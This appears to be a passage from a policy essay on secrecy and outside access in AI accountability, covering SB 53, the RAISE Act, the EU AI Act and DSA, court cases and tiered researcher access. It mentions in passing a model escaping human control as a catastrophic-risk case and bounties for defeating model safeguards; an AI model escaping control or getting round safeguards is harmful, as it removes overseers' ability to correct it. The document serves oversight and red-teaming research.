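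Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the office. Journalists cannot get these documents through a public records request. From 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised incident totals.

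New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same redaction rule. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As of October 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* has the amended wording.

The amendment weakened outside checking. Under the original bill, the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could see a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such clause. The original bill also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended grounds for redaction do not mention privacy,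 although a company could still redact personal details where another law requires it.

New York goes further than California in other ways. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider adding requirements to report or publish information. It might be able to use that power to ask for unredacted documents without a new law.

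### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the European market, though the office can allow a short delay. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that the office can interpret the results for itself. A company can redact the version it gives the office only where national security law requires it. It cannot withhold a training method from the office on the grounds that a rival might copy it, which was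 the reason Anthropic gave when it refused a British parliamentary committee.

The public gets much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the large-scale risks that the chapter covers. They can remove anything that would undermine their safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information," which sounds broader than trade secrets. The chapter does not require them to mark or explain what they remove. The public may therefore not know that anything was removed, even though the AI Office knows what it was.

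Outside evaluators get better terms under the chapter than METR did. Signatories promise an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release. They also promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators who meet certain conditions, including following a disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The example given is a finding whose disclosure would materially increase systemic risk, with no mention of competitors. But these evaluators are testing models, while METR was also reading staff surveys and internal performance data, and a company has more to lose if findings from those are published.

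### Confidentiality under the AI Act

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new text side by side. Article 78 requires regulators and others who apply the act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. The article restricts what they can do with a company's information once they have it, but does not give the company a general right to withhold it.

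Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as many hiring and credit-scoring tools, must give national market surveillance authorities full access to their documentation and to their training, validation and testing data, where the authorities need it for their work. An authority can get the source code only if it shows that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and that tests based on the data and documents have not settled the question. This order is sensible for a bias investigation, because the cause is more likely to be in the data than in the code.

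Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can use these powers indirectly. Under the amended Article 77, they ask the market surveillance authority for information, and that authority must request it from the company if necessary. They can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. An equality body could therefore look in a hiring tool's training data for the cause of its bias, which Gao and colleagues could not do from outside.

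The equality body must then keep what it obtains confidential. Rejected applicants might learn that the body found discrimination without seeing the evidence. Regulators must also delete data once they no longer need it, so a later investigator would have to go back to the company. But Article 78 makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which protects journalists and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

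Most of this probably can't be used yet. Biometric Update's *EU publishes digital omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain* reports that the Commission proposed moving the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The amended act gives the Commission until September 2027 to issue guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems already on the market, which is consistent with the later date.

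### The hidden part of the register

The AI Act sets up a database in which suppliers must register most kinds of high-risk AI system, and public authorities must register their use of these systems. Anyone will be able to search most of it, but systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

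Some of this secrecy has a real security reason. A smuggler who knows which software a border force uses to choose vehicles for inspection could learn to avoid being flagged. But the exemption covers whole areas of government. Nobody has to show that publishing a particular entry would help a criminal, so software that ranks asylum applications gets the same secrecy as a covert surveillance tool.

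Entries in the hidden section also contain less information. Under the AI Act's original annex, they omit, among other things, a short description of the data a system uses and how it works. When a police force or border agency registers its use of a system, it also leaves out the summary of its assessment of the effects on people's rights. Regulators can ask for the underlying documents separately. If a police or immigration authority built the system itself, the technical documentation stays on that authority's premises, and only regulators with the right security clearance can read it or a copy.

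An asylum seeker whose application a biased system has marked as suspicious may have no way to find out that the system exists. Nor may a lawyer or charity trying to establish whether the same thing happened to other people from that country. The people being harmed now often cannot vote or safely go home. Publishing each system's name, general purpose and error rates by group would usually do little to help anyone evade it. An authority could ask to withhold a particular entry and give its reasons to an independent body.

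The public section also nearly lost information, because the Commission had proposed that suppliers should no longer have to register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* reports that 60 organisations, public bodies and individuals wrote to oppose this. Digital Policy Alert records that the provisional deal of May 2026 included a registration requirement, and it is in the amended act. Without it, a company could have avoided both the high-risk rules and public notice through a judgement that outsiders never saw. For police and border systems, those registrations also go into the hidden section.

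### Eric Loomis's sentence

Courts consider these secrets when they affect a particular person. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge cited a high risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether people will commit further crimes, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The program's developer, Northpointe, treated its method of weighting facts as a trade secret.

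In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the program had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, reasoning that he could check the facts that went into the score, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

Someone who can check the facts given to a program may still be unable to check what the program does with them. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The two sides disagreed about how it did so, and the court could not settle the disagreement because the method was secret. The court still held that using sex was acceptable because doing so made the predictions more accurate.

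The court did require future COMPAS scores to come with a written warning that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the program classifies minority offenders. Judges cannot use a score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. A judge who reads the warning knows that the method is secret, but still cannot tell whether a particular score is wrong.

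Outsiders found evidence of bias without the formula. Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. It obtained the scores through a public records request and compared them with later arrests. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the program had labelled about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of White defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The two could debate this because the scores and outcomes were public.

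### A phone contract in Austria

The EU Court of Justice gave secrecy much less weight in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. When she asked for it, Dun & Bradstreet resisted, partly on the ground of trade secrecy.

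The court held that the company must explain, in an intelligible way, the procedure and principles it actually used to get from her data to the result. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, for example whether she would have passed with a higher income.

If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person can see. The EU Court of Justice also ruled out national laws that always put trade secrets first, which affected a rule in Austria's data protection act.

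This stops the company from judging its own claim. Nothing has to be published, because the judge can read the secret in private and order a summary. The main weakness is that the process can take longer than most people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian federal court had already ruled in the woman's favour in 2019, but the Vienna city authority declined to enforce the ruling, and more than five years later she was still arguing over what the company owed her.

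The right to an explanation also belongs to individuals. One person might learn that her postcode lowered her score, but it would take many explanations to show that the system disadvantaged an ethnic group. If an employer used a language model to reject a job applicant, the decision would be harder to explain than one made with a credit formula, but the employer could still run the application again with different details and report what changed.

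### Trade secrets in criminal trials

The law professor Rebecca Wexler made the best-known case against this kind of secrecy in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). She argued that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal trials, meaning a right to keep relevant information out of the case because it is a trade secret.

One of Wexler's main examples is the prosecution of Martell Chubbs for murder in California. His lawyers wanted the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. In 2015 an appeal court let the developer withhold it as a trade secret. Wexler thought this was probably the first time an American court had upheld a trade secret privilege in a criminal case.

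Wexler's argument starts from the purpose of trade secret law, which is to stop competitors from taking valuable information by improper means. A defendant's expert is usually not a competitor. Judges in commercial lawsuits also routinely order companies to show trade secrets to the other side under a protective order, which limits who can see the material and carries penalties for leaking it. Wexler argues that if this is safe enough for disclosure to a direct rival, it should be safe enough for disclosure to a person facing prison. A privilege would also encourage companies to claim secrecy too often.

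Developers reply that protective orders can fail, and that fewer companies will invest in forensic software if every trial puts their code at risk. They also say that the code is the wrong thing to examine. TrueAllele's developer preferred validation studies, which run the program on samples with known contents and count the errors. He said one person would need eight and a half years to read the program's roughly 170,000 lines of code.

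Validation studies have the same strengths and limits as black-box tests for bias. They measure a program's overall error rate well, but they can miss a fault that appears only in unusual cases, and a defendant's case may be one of those. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to show the defence the code for its in-house DNA program. The defence expert found an undisclosed function that dropped some data from the calculations. The laboratory defended the program, but the defence would not have known to ask about the function without seeing the code.

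A New Jersey appeals court agreed with Wexler in *State v. Pickett* (2021) and ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order. That seems the better result, because the defendant may lose years of freedom, while the developer's risk is financial and a court can reduce it.

Her argument does not fully apply to information that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because a court can order compensation only for a financial loss. But defendants and rejected job applicants almost never need such information. If one did, the court could appoint an expert with a security clearance and keep the material off ordinary computers.

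### Who decides

These arrangements differ mainly in who decides whether something stays secret. The table compares how far each reaches the present harms that outsiders investigate.

| Who decides | Examples | Bias | Privacy violations | Harm to data workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Public summaries under the EU code; COMPAS's method in *Loomis* | Only what outside tests can find | Only what outside tests can find | Not covered |
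| The company, with published reasons | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An independent body | AI Act regulators; courts and authorities after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | High-risk systems and individual automated decisions | Personal data in high-risk systems; a person's own data | How a developer labelled its data, but probably not what it paid |

Requiring companies to give reasons takes little effort and works on every document without a lawsuit. But the reasons may be bad, and nobody has to test them. An independent body can test them, but it is slow, needs expertise, and often has to keep the evidence confidential afterwards. The two methods could work well together, with companies explaining every redaction and a court or regulator examining the full text when someone had grounds to dispute the explanation. SB 53 already requires the explanations,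 and the original RAISE Act had something like the independent review.

The best provision in the California and New York laws applies only to catastrophic risk. Both states define this as a single incident, such as one involving a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping human control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool that rejected thousands of qualified Black applicants would not meet that definition. California's SB 53 also limits its new whistleblower protections to staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so they don't cover a content labeller who works for a contractor in Nairobi.

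The EU code goes a little further. Signatories must report to the AI Office when their model has led to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of finding out. A pattern of discrimination could qualify. The public does not automatically see the report.

Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. SB 53 has applied for eleven months, and the RAISE Act does not take effect until January. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is a far larger potential fine than California's $1 million. When the AI Office finds that a company's AI system breaks the AI Act, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty, while protecting confidential information.

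Perrigo could not have used any of these rules to find out how much the Kenyan workers who labelled text for ChatGPT were paid. The American laws do not require developers to disclose pay, so a developer does not even need to redact it. The AI Act gives regulators access to documentation on how a company prepared its data, which might help them identify a contractor, but the confidentiality article would limit what they could tell a journalist.

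## Tiered and vetted access

Under the AI Act, a regulator can read a hiring tool's documentation but must keep much of it confidential, and a journalist who asks for the same documentation may get nothing. Several proposals try to fill this gap. Tiered access lets different groups see different amounts of sensitive material. Vetted access is limited to people or bodies that have passed a check of identity, purpose and security.

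### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that the debate about what AI research to publish is too narrow. It points out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Holding back part of the information rarely separates good uses from bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code online and could use it in full.

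Structured access lets people use a model without getting the information they would need to rebuild it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, decides who may use it and for what, and stops users from altering or copying it. The developer can also withdraw access later, which it cannot do with a published file.

This was mainly a way to control users. An ordinary paid chatbot meets most of the definition, yet outsiders learn nothing from it about its training data. But Shevlane thought blanket secrecy was usually unnecessary, because some information about a model is of high value to society and little use for copying the model. Shevlane also suggested that developers could hand decisions about access to others, or that governments could regulate them.

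Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, studied what access outside researchers need. They reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers, some of whom had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access. Researchers could run many tests of a model's behavior by sending prompts and reading the outputs. To explain that behavior, they also needed to know how the developer had trained the model and to see at least some of the training data.

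Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", a connection to the model with more functions than customers get. Several of those functions would have helped the investigators of bias and privacy violations:

- Probability scores would let a newspaper check whether a model had learned the random numbers it planted in its articles.
- Permanent access to old versions would have kept the experiments on Codex repeatable.
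- Access to related versions of a model would have let Nasr and colleagues test ChatGPT's underlying model before its chat training.

More sensitive access would go only to more trusted researchers, and each would get the minimum their project required. A board independent of the company's own research could make these decisions. Bucknall and Trager also warned that researchers who learn about a model's training in confidence may be unable to publish results that depend on it.

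### Four levels of access

The table combines these ideas into four tiers. No developer offers all of them at present.

| Tier | What people see | Their duties | Present harms they could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Data sources, labelling contractors, hourly rates, error rates by group, complaint counts, and a list of what the company withholds | None | Low pay, large differences between groups, common complaints |
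| Registered researcher | Probability scores, old versions, and the instructions a product gives its model | Give a name and purpose; report serious flaws to the company before publishing | Bias in outputs, memorised personal details |
| Vetted auditor in a secure setting | Training data, rating instructions, copies of the model from different training stages, complaints and contracts | Pass a security check; take out only results that expose no personal or dangerous details; publish the findings | The cause of a bias, personal data in the training set, contracts that contradict public claims about pay |
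| Regulator | Anything relevant to an investigation, including unredacted reports and, if necessary, source code | Legal confidentiality; give reasons for decisions | Any of these, including harms a company has tried to hide |

Tiered access changes the result of the rule for withholding, because a smaller and better-vetted audience lowers *p*. In the earlier training recipe example, with the pessimistic estimate of *p*, publishing would cause an expected harm of 1,000 units against a value of 50, so the developer should not publish. Suppose that showing the recipe to a few auditors in a secure room cuts *p* by a factor of 1,000 and keeps half the value. The expected harm is then 1 and the value is 25, so the developer should let the auditors in. These numbers are also invented, but for most items that are dangerous in some hands and useful in others, limiting the audience does shift the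 comparison toward sharing.

A company can also use a secure room to restrict access to information it could have published. The rule allows wages and complaint counts to be public, so nobody should have to apply to see them.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains the most developed legal scheme for vetted access, which was written with social media in mind. The act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets researchers request these companies' internal data to study "systemic risks," which include harm to fundamental rights, elections and children. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and took effect on 29 October 2025.

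National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators do the vetting. Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. For most large platforms, that is the Irish media regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the project, disclose their funding, and show that they need the data and can protect it. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025).

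The coordinator has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. It also chooses how researchers will access the data. For sensitive material, it can require a secure processing environment, a computer system that records who looks at what and shows each researcher only the approved data. The rules list examples of data researchers could request, including the results of experiments that platforms run on their users and the data behind personalised recommendations.

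A company cannot refuse a request outright, but it has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change it. The text of Article 40 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* gives two grounds for doing so: the company does not have the data, or providing access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The coordinator then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the security conditions already address it. In effect, it estimates *p* × *H* for one group of readers. The European Commission says commercial considerations can change how researchers get the data but do not automatically justify refusing it.

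A company that still objects can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator can decline mediation, and if it takes part, it does not have to change its decision. The coordinator's review, the company's objection, the ruling on that objection and a full mediation can together take about 33 weeks, even if everyone meets the deadlines.

The results so far are meagre. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Companies must publish catalogues of their data so that researchers know what to ask for, but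 Weller found these superficial.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) gave a conflicting account two weeks earlier in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, writing that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data. Either way, after nearly eleven months, the new rules had produced little or nothing that the public could read.

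A separate part of Article 40 covers data that anyone can already see on a platform. Academics and nonprofit researchers can both use this provision, and they apply directly to the company. The Commission has enforced it, and issued its first fine under the DSA to X.

Article 40 will soon apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission announced on 31 August that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine, with extra duties that apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine think this could let researchers examine the model more broadly, from its training data to how it ranks sources. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is not yet clear whether ordinary conversations are covered.

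Even a generous reading would exclude a lot. A company that sells hiring software to employers will rarely have 45 million monthly users, and the pay of a data worker in Nairobi is probably not a systemic risk in the EU. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) complained that the AI Act itself set no minimum conditions for public-interest research on closed models, and that British and American proposals were not binding. The EU's code of practice has since promised evaluators some access, but only for systemic risks and only from companies that sign it.

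### A nonprofit that holds the dangerous data

The H5N1 dispute ended without a system for giving sensitive details only to people who needed them. A 2025 *Science* paper by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, came with such a system. The researchers studied whether DNA suppliers' safety checks can recognise dangerous proteins that AI has redesigned, and some of their data and code could help someone get past those checks.

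The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds this material and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want it for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement provides for wider release once the danger has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if the nonprofit closes.

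Microsoft, where Wittmann works, gave the nonprofit an endowment to run the scheme, so the nonprofit still depends somewhat on the company. But a funder that has already paid has less influence than one that decides every year whether to pay again. More importantly, a scientist who wants to challenge the findings does not need permission from the people who made them. A nonprofit could hold a developer's training data on similar terms and let privacy researchers search it.

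### Protecting researchers who do not ask

Researchers need approval to get registered or vetted access. Many of the investigations that found present harms began without approval, at some risk to the investigators. A company's terms of service may forbid the automated queries that a bias test needs, and the company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this testing. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

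A company cannot easily tell a researcher probing its filters from a criminal doing the same. The paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could explain account suspensions and hear appeals. Vouching brings back some of the problems of vetting, so appeals seem better for journalists and independent researchers.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to some model safety research, although the scope was not entirely clear. The EU's code of practice offers evaluators similar protection, but only under its chapter on systemic risks, which might not cover someone testing how a chatbot treats job applicants.

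A follow-up paper led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covers what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Software companies have long had a standard way to receive reports of security flaws, but AI developers often have no equivalent for a biased answer or a leaked address. The paper proposes a standard report form, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a coordination centre that passes reports on to other developers whose models may have the same problem. Such a centre might have helped with memorised text, which other companies' models were still reproducing two years after Nasr and colleagues warned OpenAI about the problem.

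Safe harbours give no access to documents, so they cannot replace the higher tiers. However, they require few resources, and a journalist can benefit from one without belonging to a university.

### Signing for a secret

All these schemes govern who may see an item after a company has restricted it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) addresses the decision to restrict it. Its proposal, part of a voluntary code for AI safety researchers, offers four levels of disclosure: public, public with redactions, controlled access for vetted people, and delayed release.

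A committee would decide on each restriction. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. The members would have to complete and sign a form that covers:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible and how serious the harm is;
3. whether redaction, summary figures or controlled access would reduce it;
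4. which of the four levels applies;
5. a date or condition for reconsidering.

If any entry is missing, the committee has a reason not to approve the restriction. A public log would then show the kinds of material withheld, the disclosure level, the review date and the names of those who signed. Outsiders could challenge a restriction for being too broad, a committee for being too close to the researchers, or the withholding of material past its review date. At least half the members of the committee hearing the challenge would be new.

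In Pozen's terms, the log would turn deep secrets into shallow ones. Companies would also find it awkward to cite safety for secrets unrelated to it. To hide its labelling contractors on safety grounds, for example, a company would need a named person to sign a statement explaining how terrorists could use the list.

The form has no entry for what outsiders lose, so a committee could fill in all five entries carefully and never consider *A*, the value to outside accountability. Adding an entry for it would fix this. Companies can also use their own safety team in place of the outside expert where the subject knowledge is proprietary, but claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk still need a named external reviewer.

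Putting names on decisions may also push members toward withholding, because a member who approves a release that later contributes to an attack will be remembered for it, while hardly anyone will notice a member who withheld too much. The right to challenge a restriction offsets this only if people use it.

Nobody has yet shown how such committees would work in practice. Navaie tested the wider code by scoring eight published papers against it, but this gives little evidence of how a committee would behave under pressure from an employer. In a separate pilot, none of the ten AI alignment papers examined cited an independent check of its main claim, so researchers would have to change their habits considerably to follow the code.

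### Who gets in

A company that can choose its assessors may choose friendly ones. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of an AI policy think tank, says in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework." Assessment by a friendly outsider would not be much better. The DSA deals with this fairly well, because researchers apply for access and a regulator vets them. The company can object to how the researchers will see the data, but it does not choose them. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* similarly suggests that a neutral third party could take over some of a developer's decisions about access.

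Vetting favours well-funded research organisations. Journalists, trade unions and data workers do not normally belong to a research organisation, so they cannot apply for internal data under Article 40. Universities with little money can apply but may struggle to qualify. Bruns reports that applicants need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment and security that meets international standards, and must apply separately for each platform they want to study. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the same concern about AI, that structured access could deepen existing inequalities between institutions.

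Regulators could use public money to run shared secure computers, so that small universities would not have to build their own. Researchers do not have to be based in the EU, so those at a Kenyan university could in principle apply for access. Journalists could work with academics who have access, though the academics could not simply hand over the data.

Vetted access would do little for the workers themselves. The four people who spoke to Perrigo already knew what they earned and what they had read. They needed to be able to say so without losing their jobs, which a vetting scheme cannot ensure. This is a strong reason to make companies publicly disclose workers' pay and the contractors they use, and to free workers from confidentiality clauses about their own conditions.

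Specialists in catastrophic risk also tend to get access first. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) groups what outside evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and enough time. All three would be just as useful to a bias auditor, but the paper is about dangerous capabilities. Company rewards for finding flaws often focus on the same risks. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for methods that defeated its model's safeguards across areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

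Companies have some reason to admit biosecurity auditors first, since a missed biosecurity danger could be much worse than other missed harms. But technical obstacles rarely prevent them from admitting other auditors too, because a secure room that is good enough for biosecurity data is also good enough for rating instructions. A regulator or independent board could reserve some places for people who study discrimination, privacy and labour, so that companies couldn't fill every place with one kind of expert.

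### What they may say, and what may leak

Outside evaluators who are given access may be able to say very little about what they learn. METR has published the measures it uses, as of February 2026, to protect what AI developers tell it. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda," even when both people in the conversation know which model it is. Only those working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. METR also warns about leaks through calendar entries, thin walls and prediction markets, and against confirming that it does not have access to something, since that also reveals information.

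METR's staff must base their comments about a developer on public information. They can discuss a specific published finding, but should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no laboratory is close to doing some task, except in an official statement. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that several rivals have to trust, but they prevent some of the best-informed people in the field from speaking freely about it. Companies' right to redact METR's reports can restrict disclosure further.

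Confidentiality is less harmful if it covers the raw material but not the conclusions, as under Article 40, which requires researchers to publish their results. Access agreements could also let a second team repeat an analysis in the same secure environment, so readers would not depend on one person's interpretation of evidence they cannot see.

Every extra reader adds to the real danger of leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats this as a problem for evaluators as well as developers, because an attacker might find the evaluator easier to break into. METR, an evaluator, allows most logins only from approved devices, tests its security at least once a year, gets continuing advice from outside security experts, and logs slips and near misses. These measures cannot guarantee that nothing will leak.

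The harm from a leak depends on what is stolen. Stolen model weights could never be recovered, so losing them would be more serious than losing a list of contractors, which would embarrass the company. Auditors of present harms seldom need to take weights away, and can often have their calculations run where the data is held. Bucknall and Trager describe a method from the nonprofit OpenMined in which auditors write their code using fake data, and the company then runs it on the real system and gives them the result without handing over the underlying files.

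### Public evidence or trusted verdicts

In the September 2026 essay on transparent evidence, Cotra doubts that outside assessors' main job should be checking companies' vague claims about losing control of AI. Cotra wants assessors to produce evidence as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of what they find as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an assessor was not lying, but they could form their own judgements on the hard scientific questions.

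Cotra gives three reasons. Rival companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing methods privately is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could join in. Published evidence also lets people judge the assessors, which makes it harder for a company to hire overly friendly ones.

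Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in August 2026, its published report described its methods but omitted its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as METR can.

This is a serious challenge to tiered access, because a vetted auditor who reports only a verdict from a secure room is asking for trust that Cotra thinks a young science does not yet warrant. The argument is about loss of control, and it applies unevenly to present harms. Bias testing is more mature, since researchers have sent out matched job applications for decades. But its results still depend on the test's design, so readers need the prompts and the counts as well as the conclusion. Checking pay takes hardly any science, because it only requires looking for the hourly rate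 in the contract.

Some evidence, such as a set of virology questions or people's medical records, can never be public. Outsiders will get at most the conclusions of vetted assessors, and it would be safer to have several independent assessors than one. Most of the evidence that investigators of present harms need has only a small sensitive part, and an assessor could publish nearly everything else.

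### Following one suspicion through the tiers

Imagine a sociologist at a small university who suspects that a hiring tool marks down Black applicants. The vendor built the tool on a large language model. The figures that follow are invented.

In its public summary, the vendor reports that 30% of Black applicants and 30% of White applicants pass the first screening. These equal rates don't establish that the screening is fair, because the figures combine every kind of job and the two groups may have had different qualifications. The vendor also names the underlying model, so the sociologist knows what to ask about next.

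**Registered researcher.** The sociologist gives her name and purpose, and gets to query the version that employers use, with the vendor's own instructions included. She submits 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the names. In 9,100 pairs the tool treats both applicants alike. In 500 it passes only the White applicant and in 400 only the Black one. If the tool had no preference, those 900 pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. She checks with

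**z = (b − c) / √(b + c)**

where *b* and *c* are the two counts. The result is 100 / 30, or about 3.3, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven roughly once in 1,000 tests.

The overall gap is only one percentage point, but she finds a larger one when she separates the pairs by job. In the 2,000 pairs for work with customers, the tool passed only the White applicant 220 times and only the Black applicant 130 times, a gap of 4.5 points. In the other 8,000 pairs, the gap is about 0.1 points. She reports this to the vendor, waits the agreed time and publishes it. Without a registration scheme, she could have tried the same test through an employer's account, and a safe harbour would have protected her from losing that account or being sued.

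**Vetted auditor.** She still does not know the cause. She cannot use the DSA to get access, because the vendor has far too few users. If the same bias appeared in job recommendations on LinkedIn, which the EU lists as a very large platform, she could apply for data access under Article 40. Here she has to persuade the vendor and the model's developer to give her access.

Suppose they agree. In a secure environment, she tests copies of the model from before and after the vendor's own training. The gap for customer-facing jobs is 0.4 points before and 4.5 after. She then finds 3,000 training examples in which raters scored applicants for "client fit" and gave lower marks to those with Black names. At her request, the vendor retrains a copy without these examples, and the gap falls to 0.5. She leaves with the counts and a description of the cause, but not the raters' names or the applications.

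The same folder contains the raters' contract, which pays so little per application that they can spend only about 20 seconds on each. That might help explain the careless scores, and a labour investigator would want to know it. But her approval covers only bias, so she may not be free to publish it. Narrow approvals protect privacy, but they can also hide one kind of harm from people looking for another. Her agreement should let her tell a labour regulator that the contract is worth reading.

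**Regulator.** The sociologist tested the tool on made-up applicants, so she cannot say how many real ones it rejected. A market surveillance authority in the EU will be able to demand the records once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. If 50,000 Black applicants sought customer-facing jobs through the tool, and the gap in real use matched the one in her test, about 2,250 would have missed a first interview because of it. The authority can require the vendor to correct the tool. It must protect the vendor's trade secrets, but the number of people affected is not a trade secret, and publishing it would give rejected applicants a reason to ask how the tool scored them.
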